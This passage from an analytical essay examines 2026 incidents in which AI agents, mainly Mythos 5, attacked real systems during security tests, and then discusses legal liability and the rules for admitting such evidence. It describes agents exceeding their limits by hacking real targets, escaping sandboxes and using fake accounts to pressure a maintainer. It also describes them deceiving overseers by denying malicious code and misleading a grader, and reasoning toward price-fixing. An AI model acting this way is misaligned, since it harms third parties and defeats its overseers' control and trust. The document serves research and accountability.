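The comparison for the research model doesn't rule this out. An answer in which the model agrees to stop contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely described the text would show the same difference. The comparison group may also have included only 15 answers, because the model carried on in 210 of the 225 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target. Even if the signals occurred in 5% of such answers, a group of 15 would contain none about half the time.

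A better control would run the same NLA on an exercise whose internet really is simulated. The model's argument would then be correct, so the model would have less to rationalize. If "real" and "rationalizing" appeared about as often in the NLA's output there, neither would be evidence of hidden doubt.

Anthropic calls the readings inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right. The readings agree with the evidence from the questions and re-runs, which would support the same conclusion without them. The readings also concern whether the model meant what it said about its surroundings, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown what it was trying to achieve.

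### The attribution Anthropic reached

Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task, and found no goal beyond that task. This is mainly a conclusion about conduct. While trying to get a PyPI account, for instance, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email address, which it needed for the account. In isolation, the search for cryptocurrency resembles an agent acquiring resources for itself.

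Experiments on the research model provide better evidence against an independent goal. That model had started attacking neighbouring systems on the network after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic restarted it from the point where it discovered the shutdown, with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time. An agent with an independent goal of breaking into systems should have continued at least sometimes. The result also means that the operator contributed to the attacks by not originally giving the model a way to end the task. Anthropic describes no equivalent test for Mythos 5, the model it was most concerned about.

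In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. In its reasoning, it described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In unedited re-runs, the model accessed the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the rate at about 67%. A banner stating that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to about 23%, with nearly all of that access read-only, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The conduct therefore depended on whether the model treated the access as authorized, and Anthropic could establish this without reading any activations.

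Mythos 5's fault also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks, it tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs. This fits the hybrid explanation from the pricing case, in which training leaves a model ready to exceed its limits in pursuit of any assigned target. The behavior may be less unusual than Anthropic suggests. Its own figures put the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%, although it describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape.

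### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training. During Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards on tasks, a classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of early episodes and 2.0% of late ones. If the rewards had directly encouraged this reasoning, the rate should have risen. But the classifier looked for written excuses, so it would have missed a model that learned to take the same shortcuts without writing one.

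Some training episodes did resemble the incident. In about 0.025% of them, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a "sandbox anyway". The model was right that the environment was simulated, since the websites in those tasks were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may come to assume it's in one whenever it is unsure.

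The evidence is clearer about what could have reduced the fault. Anthropic had developed a few exercises to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the version without them. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls this decision a mistake.

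In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger set of such exercises. A model grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway copy averaged about 5.2. Mythos 5, which had continued training from the same copy, averaged about 4.1, and the version with more exercises averaged about 2.8. Both kinds of training reduced a bias that was already present at the midway point, so the experiment shows how Anthropic could have weakened the bias but not where it came from.

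Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers trained to do this attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. Such training can therefore cause this kind of conduct, but the result doesn't establish that it did in Mythos 5.

### Two investigations of the GitHub attack

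The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident in July. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 failed to solve an exercise by the intended methods, then noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model mistook an unrelated public project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

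AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026), AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, which means the other six models did so in one of their 79. That difference points to the model, but AISI also said that misconfigured prompts had made the task harder in some runs and pushed the model towards worse behaviour, so part of the cause lay with the operator.

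In a passage of its August report that Willison quotes, AISI was at first uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. The model's written reasoning could be read either way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model wrote "GitHub is genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

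In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with re-runs. They compacted the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code into a summary, and edited it to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

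After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued to attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

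They also listed 15 kinds of reasoning they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction. This supports their hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", although the list depends on their own judgement of what is invalid.

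Anthropic's analysis appeared on the same day in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae, an explicit warning in the model's notes that it could harm real people reduced the rate from 83% to 13% if the warning came before the attack. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic again attributed this to momentum and found no goals beyond the task.

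The two investigations seem to disagree about whether information about real people changes what the model does, perhaps because the researchers added different information at different times. Anthropic's successful edit was a direct warning before the attack began, while AISI mostly supplied facts about the maintainer when the model was about to submit its code. When AISI gave a direct order, attacks fell to 12%, almost the same as Anthropic's 13%. Mythos 5 seems to respond much more to being told what not to do than to facts that should lead it to the same conclusion. In the retailer's case, an explicit ban on contacting rivals might therefore prevent most price offers, but the model would still be poor at recognizing unwritten limits.

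Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to answering direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their main findings come from re-runs, direct questions and the model's full chain of thought. The press accounts of Anthropic's October analysis also describe replays, with no reading of activations. The attribution in the GitHub case therefore relies little, if at all, on interpretability.

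### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

Internal readings featured more prominently in reports on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In testing, the model took reckless actions, such as using low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. The most severe episodes involved earlier versions of the model.

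Activity in a "concealment" feature seems more relevant to misconduct than a reading about whether the internet was real, because a model that represents its own action as something to hide may also represent it as forbidden. However, the feature might respond to the subject matter, since credentials are secrets that people try to hide. As with a "price-fixing" feature, investigators would need to check it in episodes where the model behaved properly, such as by reporting credentials it found.

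The macro episode is a better example of what such readings can add. NLA descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview had left a false statement in a script to mislead a grader. This gave investigators a possible motive to test, which they could not have found in the transcript. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview seemed even more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6, so it is plausible that the model meant to deceive a grader it assumed was there.

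Even if that interpretation is right, the model was trying to get a good score on an assigned task. A model with a learned goal of its own might also hide what it was doing, so investigators can't use signs of concealment to tell the two apart. In the GitHub case, investigators didn't need activations to find concealment. iTnews reports that when another user called the submitted code malicious, Mythos 5 denied wrongdoing and quietly replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

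### Price-fixing in a simulated business

One test comes much closer to the retailer's case. Anthropic says in its September assessment that Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a business evaluation, although the model had previously described the practice as unethical. Anthropic cites this as an earlier example of biased reasoning, but covers it in one sentence and gives neither the model's instructions nor any reading of its activations.

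The evidence isn't enough to attribute the price-fixing to a learned goal. The model could have sought profit because it was instructed to make as much money as possible, as the retailer's agents do when instructed to "maximize margin." It had called price-fixing unethical, so it wasn't acting out of simple ignorance, but it could have been obeying its instruction, playing a ruthless manager, or pursuing profit for its own sake.

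The price-fixing and the break-ins may share a cause. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, so whatever training left in one's weights is probably in the other's too. Calling price-fixing unethical and then doing it also resembles the gap Järviniemi and colleagues found between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks. If the cause is the same, a model trained with more exercises in respecting limits should fix prices less often under the same instruction. Anthropic has such a model from its training experiment and could run it through the business test.

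Activations would also be useful in this test, because the order of events matters. If the model settled on price-fixing before writing its justification, a probe might predict the decision from activations taken before the justification began. Investigators could train the probe on other runs and compare its prediction with a text-only prediction from the same point. An early prediction would support the claim that the justification was a rationalization, but it wouldn't show whether the profit target came from training or from the prompt.

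### Developers as their own investigators

Anthropic investigated its own models in all of these cases, and an outside body investigated in parallel only for the GitHub attack. In the September incidents, Anthropic had trained the models and was also running the tests. In its July account, it blamed the test environment and placed little blame on the model. The September account is more credible, partly because it was less convenient for Anthropic, which admitted both the earlier error and a training decision it now regrets. AISI had a similar conflict of interest in the GitHub case because it was the operator and had written the prompts.

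Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, and it agreed to METR's investigation of the break-ins. For the GitHub case, Järviniemi and colleagues report that a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic analysed the unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings, and that AISI is also sharing them with METR. But outsiders don't have the weights, so the NLA and template-lens results are the hardest part of Anthropic's assessment for them to verify.

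Newer models attacked less often in the re-runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement in Opus 5.5 may come partly from awareness, because that model more often raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulations too readily.

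Anthropic sells the newer models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is also in the best position to find out. Its researchers could steer a newer model's activations away from the idea of a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they checked their NLA, and count how often the attacks return. If the attacks returned at a rate close to Mythos 5's, the disposition would still be in the weights.

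## Where a model's goals matter in liability and regulation

A finding about a model's goals helps a court or regulator only if it bears on something someone has to prove. Most of the relevant law concerns what companies did, knew or should have expected, so shoppers who overpaid for detergent might win against the retailer without showing what its AI agents were trying to do. A learned goal matters more when the retailer and the model's developer argue over who should pay.

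### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. How much care is reasonable depends largely on what the defendant could have foreseen. A careful retailer might have expected that an agent told to "maximize margin" and able to message rivals would eventually propose a price floor. If so, the retailer should have banned the contact or at least read the messages. A claim against the developer would depend on whether its tests showed the model breaking limits to reach a target, and whether it warned its customers.

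A learned goal could help or hurt the developer's case. If the developer saw signs of the goal before release, the agreement was easier to foresee. If no available test could have found the goal, the developer can argue that it took reasonable care. The developer's pre-release test records may therefore matter more than anything investigators later find in the model's activations.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) make a similar argument about recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence accumulates that agents keep pursuing objectives despite obstacles, companies find it harder to plead ignorance. A company that declines to run available stress tests might be guilty of wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge. The same argument could eventually apply to a company that declines to read a model's activations, but only once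 the readings are reliable enough that a careful developer would use them. Given the error rates in the audits so far, that may take some time.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows how a plaintiff can use a model's dispositions without proving where they came from. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither is a negligence claim, but the California Attorney General's Office also relies on foreseeability in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their assigned tasks. On this argument, a model's bad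 disposition is a reason for the developer to take more care and does not excuse the result.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. A problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, though OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported the filing.

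The retailer's shoppers would probably not rely on negligence, because in many places it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an overcharge.

### Product liability

A claimant in a product liability case has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. US courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They used to treat most software as information or a service, which kept it outside these rules. Gervais and Nay discuss a 2025 case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court let claims about a chatbot's design proceed after a 14-year-old user's suicide. The court didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or intended any harm.

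Developers sometimes create the alternative design themselves. Someone harmed by Mythos 5 could point to the version that Anthropic trained to respect limits but didn't release, and Anthropic could answer that that version was less usable, without either side needing to read the model's activations.

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it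 never intended the model to learn a goal.

The directive wouldn't help the retailer's shoppers either. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used professionally. It could cover burst pipes, for example, if an AI agent that runs a home's heating at the lowest possible cost switched it off during a frost.

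The household would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the household has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must then presume certain facts unless the defendant rebuts them:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
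- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and the household shows that they are likely.

The household could therefore win by showing that the agent switched off the heating in freezing weather. It wouldn't need to know whether the agent had a learned goal of saving money or was following its cost instruction. The duty to disclose covers evidence the defendant has, such as stored test results. It is doubtful whether a court could use this duty to make a developer take new readings of a model's activations.

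Internal evidence would be more useful to the companies. The maker of the heating system and the developer of the model inside it might both be liable to the household, and whichever paid could try to recover money from the other. Both would therefore have reason to find out whether the model or the cost instruction was at fault. In many EU countries, a developer could also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Better interpretability tools would weaken that defence by making more defects discoverable.

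### Whether agents can make an agreement

Competition law fits the retailer's case best, but applying it requires working out who agreed to what. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that the companies committed themselves to a common scheme. Matching a rival's prices isn't enough, because companies are allowed to watch each other and react independently. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

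If two sales managers had exchanged the messages that the retailer's agents sent and received, they would have made an agreement. Courts would have to decide whether software can make one on a company's behalf when no manager knew. Contract law offers some support for the view that it can. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. Gervais and Nay add that a company giving an agent a broad mandate, such as "optimize pricing", normally bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Neither argument guarantees that a court would find a conspiracy.

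A 2016 EU ruling, *VM Remonts*, suggests that the retailer's liability could depend on whether a court compares the pricing agent to an employee or to an independent contractor. A company is normally responsible when its employees collude. The Court of Justice held that it is responsible for an independent contractor's collusion only if the contractor was really working under the company's direction or control, the company knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. If a court treated the agent like an employee, the retailer would have little defence. If it treated the agent like a contractor, the retailer could still be liable because it wrote the agent's instructions and could have foreseen what they might lead to.

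The source of the agent's goal has little bearing on the retailer's liability. An agreement between competitors to fix minimum prices is normally illegal whatever their motive, so the retailer gains nothing by showing that its agent learned during training to pursue profit.

Internal evidence might matter more if the agents had never exchanged messages, as in Lee and Park's simulated markets. If several chains use the same developer's model and all charge high prices, a disposition shared by every copy could explain this without any agreement between the companies. Investigators might also look for signs that an agent treated a rival's price rise as an offer to cooperate. But it is lawful for an agent to predict that its rival will match an increase, and an agent doing so may have very similar activations.

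### What California's AB 316 leaves open

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have harmed a plaintiff from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Evidence of a learned goal might seem to support that defence. If shoppers sued under California law, the retailer couldn't escape liability by arguing that its agents had acted on their own. Neither could the developer, and the word "modified" would cover a retailer that fine-tuned the model.

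The law doesn't make these companies automatically liable. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". These provisions weren't in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) as introduced. The final law doesn't define exactly where the barred defence ends. A developer may argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the model would contact rivals", even if its evidence is that the model acted without instructions. Courts may find it hard to separate this permitted argument about foreseeability from the barred defence.

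Evidence of a learned goal therefore remains useful for dividing responsibility between companies. A model is presumably neither a person nor an entity in this sense, so a jury couldn't assign it part of the fault. But the retailer could use tests of the model to argue that the developer had supplied the agent without disclosing its readiness to break limits. The developer could answer that the offers nearly stopped under a neutral instruction. If most of the offers required both the model's readiness and the retailer's instruction, both arguments would have merit. A court would still have to decide which company acted less reasonably, which it couldn't determine from counts of offers.

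AB 316 preserves evidence about comparative fault but doesn't create a right to share every kind of damages. If the shoppers sued under federal competition law instead, the retailer would be bound by *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), where the Supreme Court held that a company sued for price-fixing can't make other participants contribute to the damages. The retailer would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, for example a promise in it that the model would respect explicit legal limits.

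### Offences that require intent or knowledge

Some offences require the defendant to have acted with a particular purpose or with knowledge of certain facts. A company has no mind, so courts must decide whose state of mind counts. In the United States they generally use *respondeat superior*, under which a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's purpose or knowledge then counts as the company's.

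Diamantis argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that the ordinary doctrine, which attributes employees' conduct and mental states to their company, fails when software replaces the employee. Algorithms aren't employees and have no mental states in law, so there may be nothing to attribute. One of his examples is competing retailers whose pricing algorithms settle on matching prices above the competitive level. The doctrine still works if an employee designed the algorithm to break the law, but more often no such employee exists. A careless designer could make the company liable for an offence that requires only negligence or recklessness, but many of the most serious corporate offences require purpose or knowledge.

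Under this doctrine, a learned profit goal in the retailer's model wouldn't supply the missing state of mind. Investigators might do better to look for a person who knew. If a manager read the messages in the third week and let them continue, the retailer had knowledge from then on, whatever caused the first offer. Emails and access logs would be much better evidence of what the manager knew than the model's activations.

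### Should the law recognize an AI's intent?

Legal scholars disagree about how to fill the gap that Diamantis describes. Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards, because they assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence by a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the law could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

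In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made threats had some awareness of how others would take them, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason for requiring a guilty mind doesn't apply to today's programs, which have no freedom of speech to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

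This argument doesn't depend entirely on the premise that AI lacks intentions. Even if researchers proved that the retailer's model had a learned goal, the model would have no political liberty for a stricter standard to threaten. Proving that the model had no such goal wouldn't help the retailer either, because the law would ascribe the intention anyway. The proposal is less convincing for criminal punishment, because a retailer that supervised its agents poorly would be convicted of an offence meant for companies that fix prices deliberately.

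Diamantis proposes to extend the idea of a corporate mind to companies that use algorithms in employees' roles. The law would treat such a company as having the mental states it would have if employees had behaved in the same way. The retailer whose AI agents negotiated a price floor would be in the same position as one whose sales staff did. This avoids penalizing automation more heavily than human labour and doesn't require deciding whether the model itself has a mind.

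In a later version, which Diamantis calls the Labor Model, an algorithm counts as an employee when it and the company share substantial benefit and control, according to the NYU Journal of Law & Business. The source of a goal could matter here, because the retailer might argue that it had no control over what the developer trained into the model. That argument seems weak, because the retailer chose the agent's instructions and tools and could have shut the agent down.

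Both versions focus on the algorithm's behaviour and its role in the company, so they too could work without internal evidence. But courts also consider private notes when judging an employee's purpose. Treating an agent the same way might lead them to consider its chain of thought and, if they trusted the methods, readings of its activations. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) goes further by proposing formal metrics for corporate knowledge that a court could use.

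Gervais and Nay give more weight to what the AI does. They treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility and would let courts regard an AI's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes but not others. They list five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. In their 50 experimental trials, agents faced a series of failures and never drifted from their objective, even when they gave up trying to carry it out.

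Persistence in this sense isn't evidence of a learned goal, because the agents were pursuing an objective that someone had assigned. A pricing agent that was only following the instruction "maximize margin" could fully satisfy the second factor. A court that followed Gervais and Nay might find the price agreement intentional without knowing whether training or the retailer's instruction had caused it.

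Under their opacity factor, they suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that can't explain its system's behaviour, or accept weaker evidence of the link between the system's design and the harm. A developer that could use interpretability to explain the price offers convincingly would avoid some of this, so it would have a reason to invest in the explanation, but also to prefer explanations that blame the retailer.

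Despite these differences, none of these scholars wants to punish the AI. Gervais and Nay say that an agent's persistence helps show what risks the people who deployed it knowingly took, but doesn't transfer a guilty mind to the machine. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to obey human laws. Developers would then consider, before anyone was harmed, whether training had left a model ready to break the law.

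### What regulators must find

The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer without proving that its model had a goal. The table shows what each must establish under the EU's AI Act and the FTC Act.

| Action | What the regulator must find | How a learned goal could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a developer to comply with its basic duties (AI Act, Article 93) | Measures are necessary and appropriate to make it comply, for example with its documentation duties | Hardly at all |
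| Ask it to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation of the model gave serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU | A disposition that persists under many operators' instructions could support the concern |
| Ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | If a different instruction would prevent the harm, a recall is harder to justify |
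| Fine it (Article 101) | It intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules, withheld information or access, or failed to carry out a requested measure | Only as evidence of what the developer knew or neglected |
| Act against an unfair practice (FTC Act, Section 5) | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury | It could make further injury more likely |
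| Act against a deceptive practice (Section 5) | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions | It could show that a claim about safety was false |

The word "intentionally" in Article 101 refers to the developer. If a model deliberately deceived its operator, the developer could be fined only if it had itself broken a rule, intentionally or negligently. However, a model's tendencies can matter directly when developers assess systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. One retailer's price floor for detergent probably wouldn't be a systemic risk, but a model that offered price floors for thousands of operators might pose one.

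The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to harm or mislead anyone. In the pricing case, it could argue that the retailer's practice was unfair because shoppers paid more and had no way to detect the agreement. It could also call the conduct an unfair method of competition, which Section 5 prohibits separately. The FTC has used that rule against companies that invited rivals to collude, even when no rival accepted. An offer of a price floor could therefore be enough, even without a finding that the agents agreed.

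The FTC is investigating AI developers over incidents like those of 2026. On 30 September it confirmed a broad inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that officials also intended to question executives under oath. A subpoena gathers evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

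Eight US states sued OpenAI in the same month under their own consumer protection laws. Their central allegation, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), is that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. For such a claim, a developer's internal test results would be valuable evidence if they contradicted its advertising, whether the tests measured behaviour or activations.

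According to The News International, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks should be liable for any harm. This rule would make the model's goals irrelevant to liability when the developer is also the operator. It wouldn't settle the retailer's case, because one company trained the model and another gave it instructions.

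## Whether the evidence would be admitted and would suffice

Suppose the retailer sues the developer for breach of contract and calls an expert to testify that the model had a learned goal of profit. In a US federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear this testimony. If the judge admits it, the jury decides how much to believe it.

The judge and the jury can both apply a "more likely than not" standard, the judge to the expert's method and the jury to the retailer's case. An audit like the one in the worked example, whose positive finding left a 36% probability of a learned goal, might therefore satisfy the judge but not persuade the jury. A judge can also exclude a correct reading because the side offering it can't show that the method works.

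### What Rule 702 requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. Since an amendment in 2023, the side offering a qualified expert has had to show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
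- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges were already supposed to apply this standard, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that problems arose because many courts had left the requirements for the jury to weigh. The amendment also reworded the last requirement to focus on the expert's opinion, so an expert who uses a good method can still fail this requirement by claiming too much.

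To judge reliability, courts usually start from the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The factors are flexible. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a court admitted an analysis of cryptocurrency transactions although nobody had compiled an error rate for the software behind it.

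The retailer's expert might present a probe's high score for coordination just before the first offer, an NLA description of the agent as looking for a way to keep prices up, and an ablation that cut the offers from 62 to 9 in 100 re-runs. The table gives a rough assessment of each. Its last row is a judgement based on published criticism, not on a survey of researchers.

| Factor | Probe score | NLA description | Ablation result |
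|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Others can test the probe on new passages, but few have a known motive | Others can check claims about the transcript, but not claims about motive | Others can repeat the experiment on the same weights |
| Peer review | Years of published research and criticism | A short record, since the method dates from 2026 | Years of research, with disputes about interpretation |
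| Error rate | Measurable for topics, largely unknown for motives | Many false claims about the input text, no established rate for motives | Sampling error is easy to calculate, but the risk of picking the wrong cause is not |
| Standards | No agreed way to choose layers, thresholds or training examples | No agreed number of tokens or runs | Standard formulas, but no agreed set of comparisons |
| General acceptance | As evidence that activations contain some information | As a source of leads | As a test of influence on behaviour |

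The NLA description is the hardest of the three to defend. NLA descriptions often contain false claims about text that anyone can check, so a judge has little reason to trust them about motives. In *In re Celsius Network* (2023), a court excluded a valuation report written by AI, partly because the expert who commissioned it hadn't reviewed the underlying sources. An expert who simply read out NLA descriptions would invite the same objection. Investigators would be safer using the descriptions only to explain how they found the direction they later ablated.

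The ablation result is the easiest to defend. The ablation reduced the offers by 53 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42 to 64, and the developer's expert can repeat the runs. But the interval covers only chance variation between runs, not the possibility that the ablation also removed something else.

Much therefore depends on how the expert words the opinion. If the probe passed its controls, a court could well admit testimony that the activations before the first offer resembled those from known cases of coordination. It would probably exclude testimony, based on the same score, that the model wanted profit. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great.

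### Proposed Rule 707 and the judges' manual

Rule 702 already applies to experts who rely on AI tools. But no federal evidence rule squarely stops a non-expert witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). In the pricing case, a manager might ask the model why it contacted rivals and then repeat its answer in court.

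Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish it in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule could cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that the need to pay for technical experts would favour richer parties.

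In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panelists at an October meeting had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. A linear probe is hard to classify this way because it makes predictions but does little more than multiply and add. In November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

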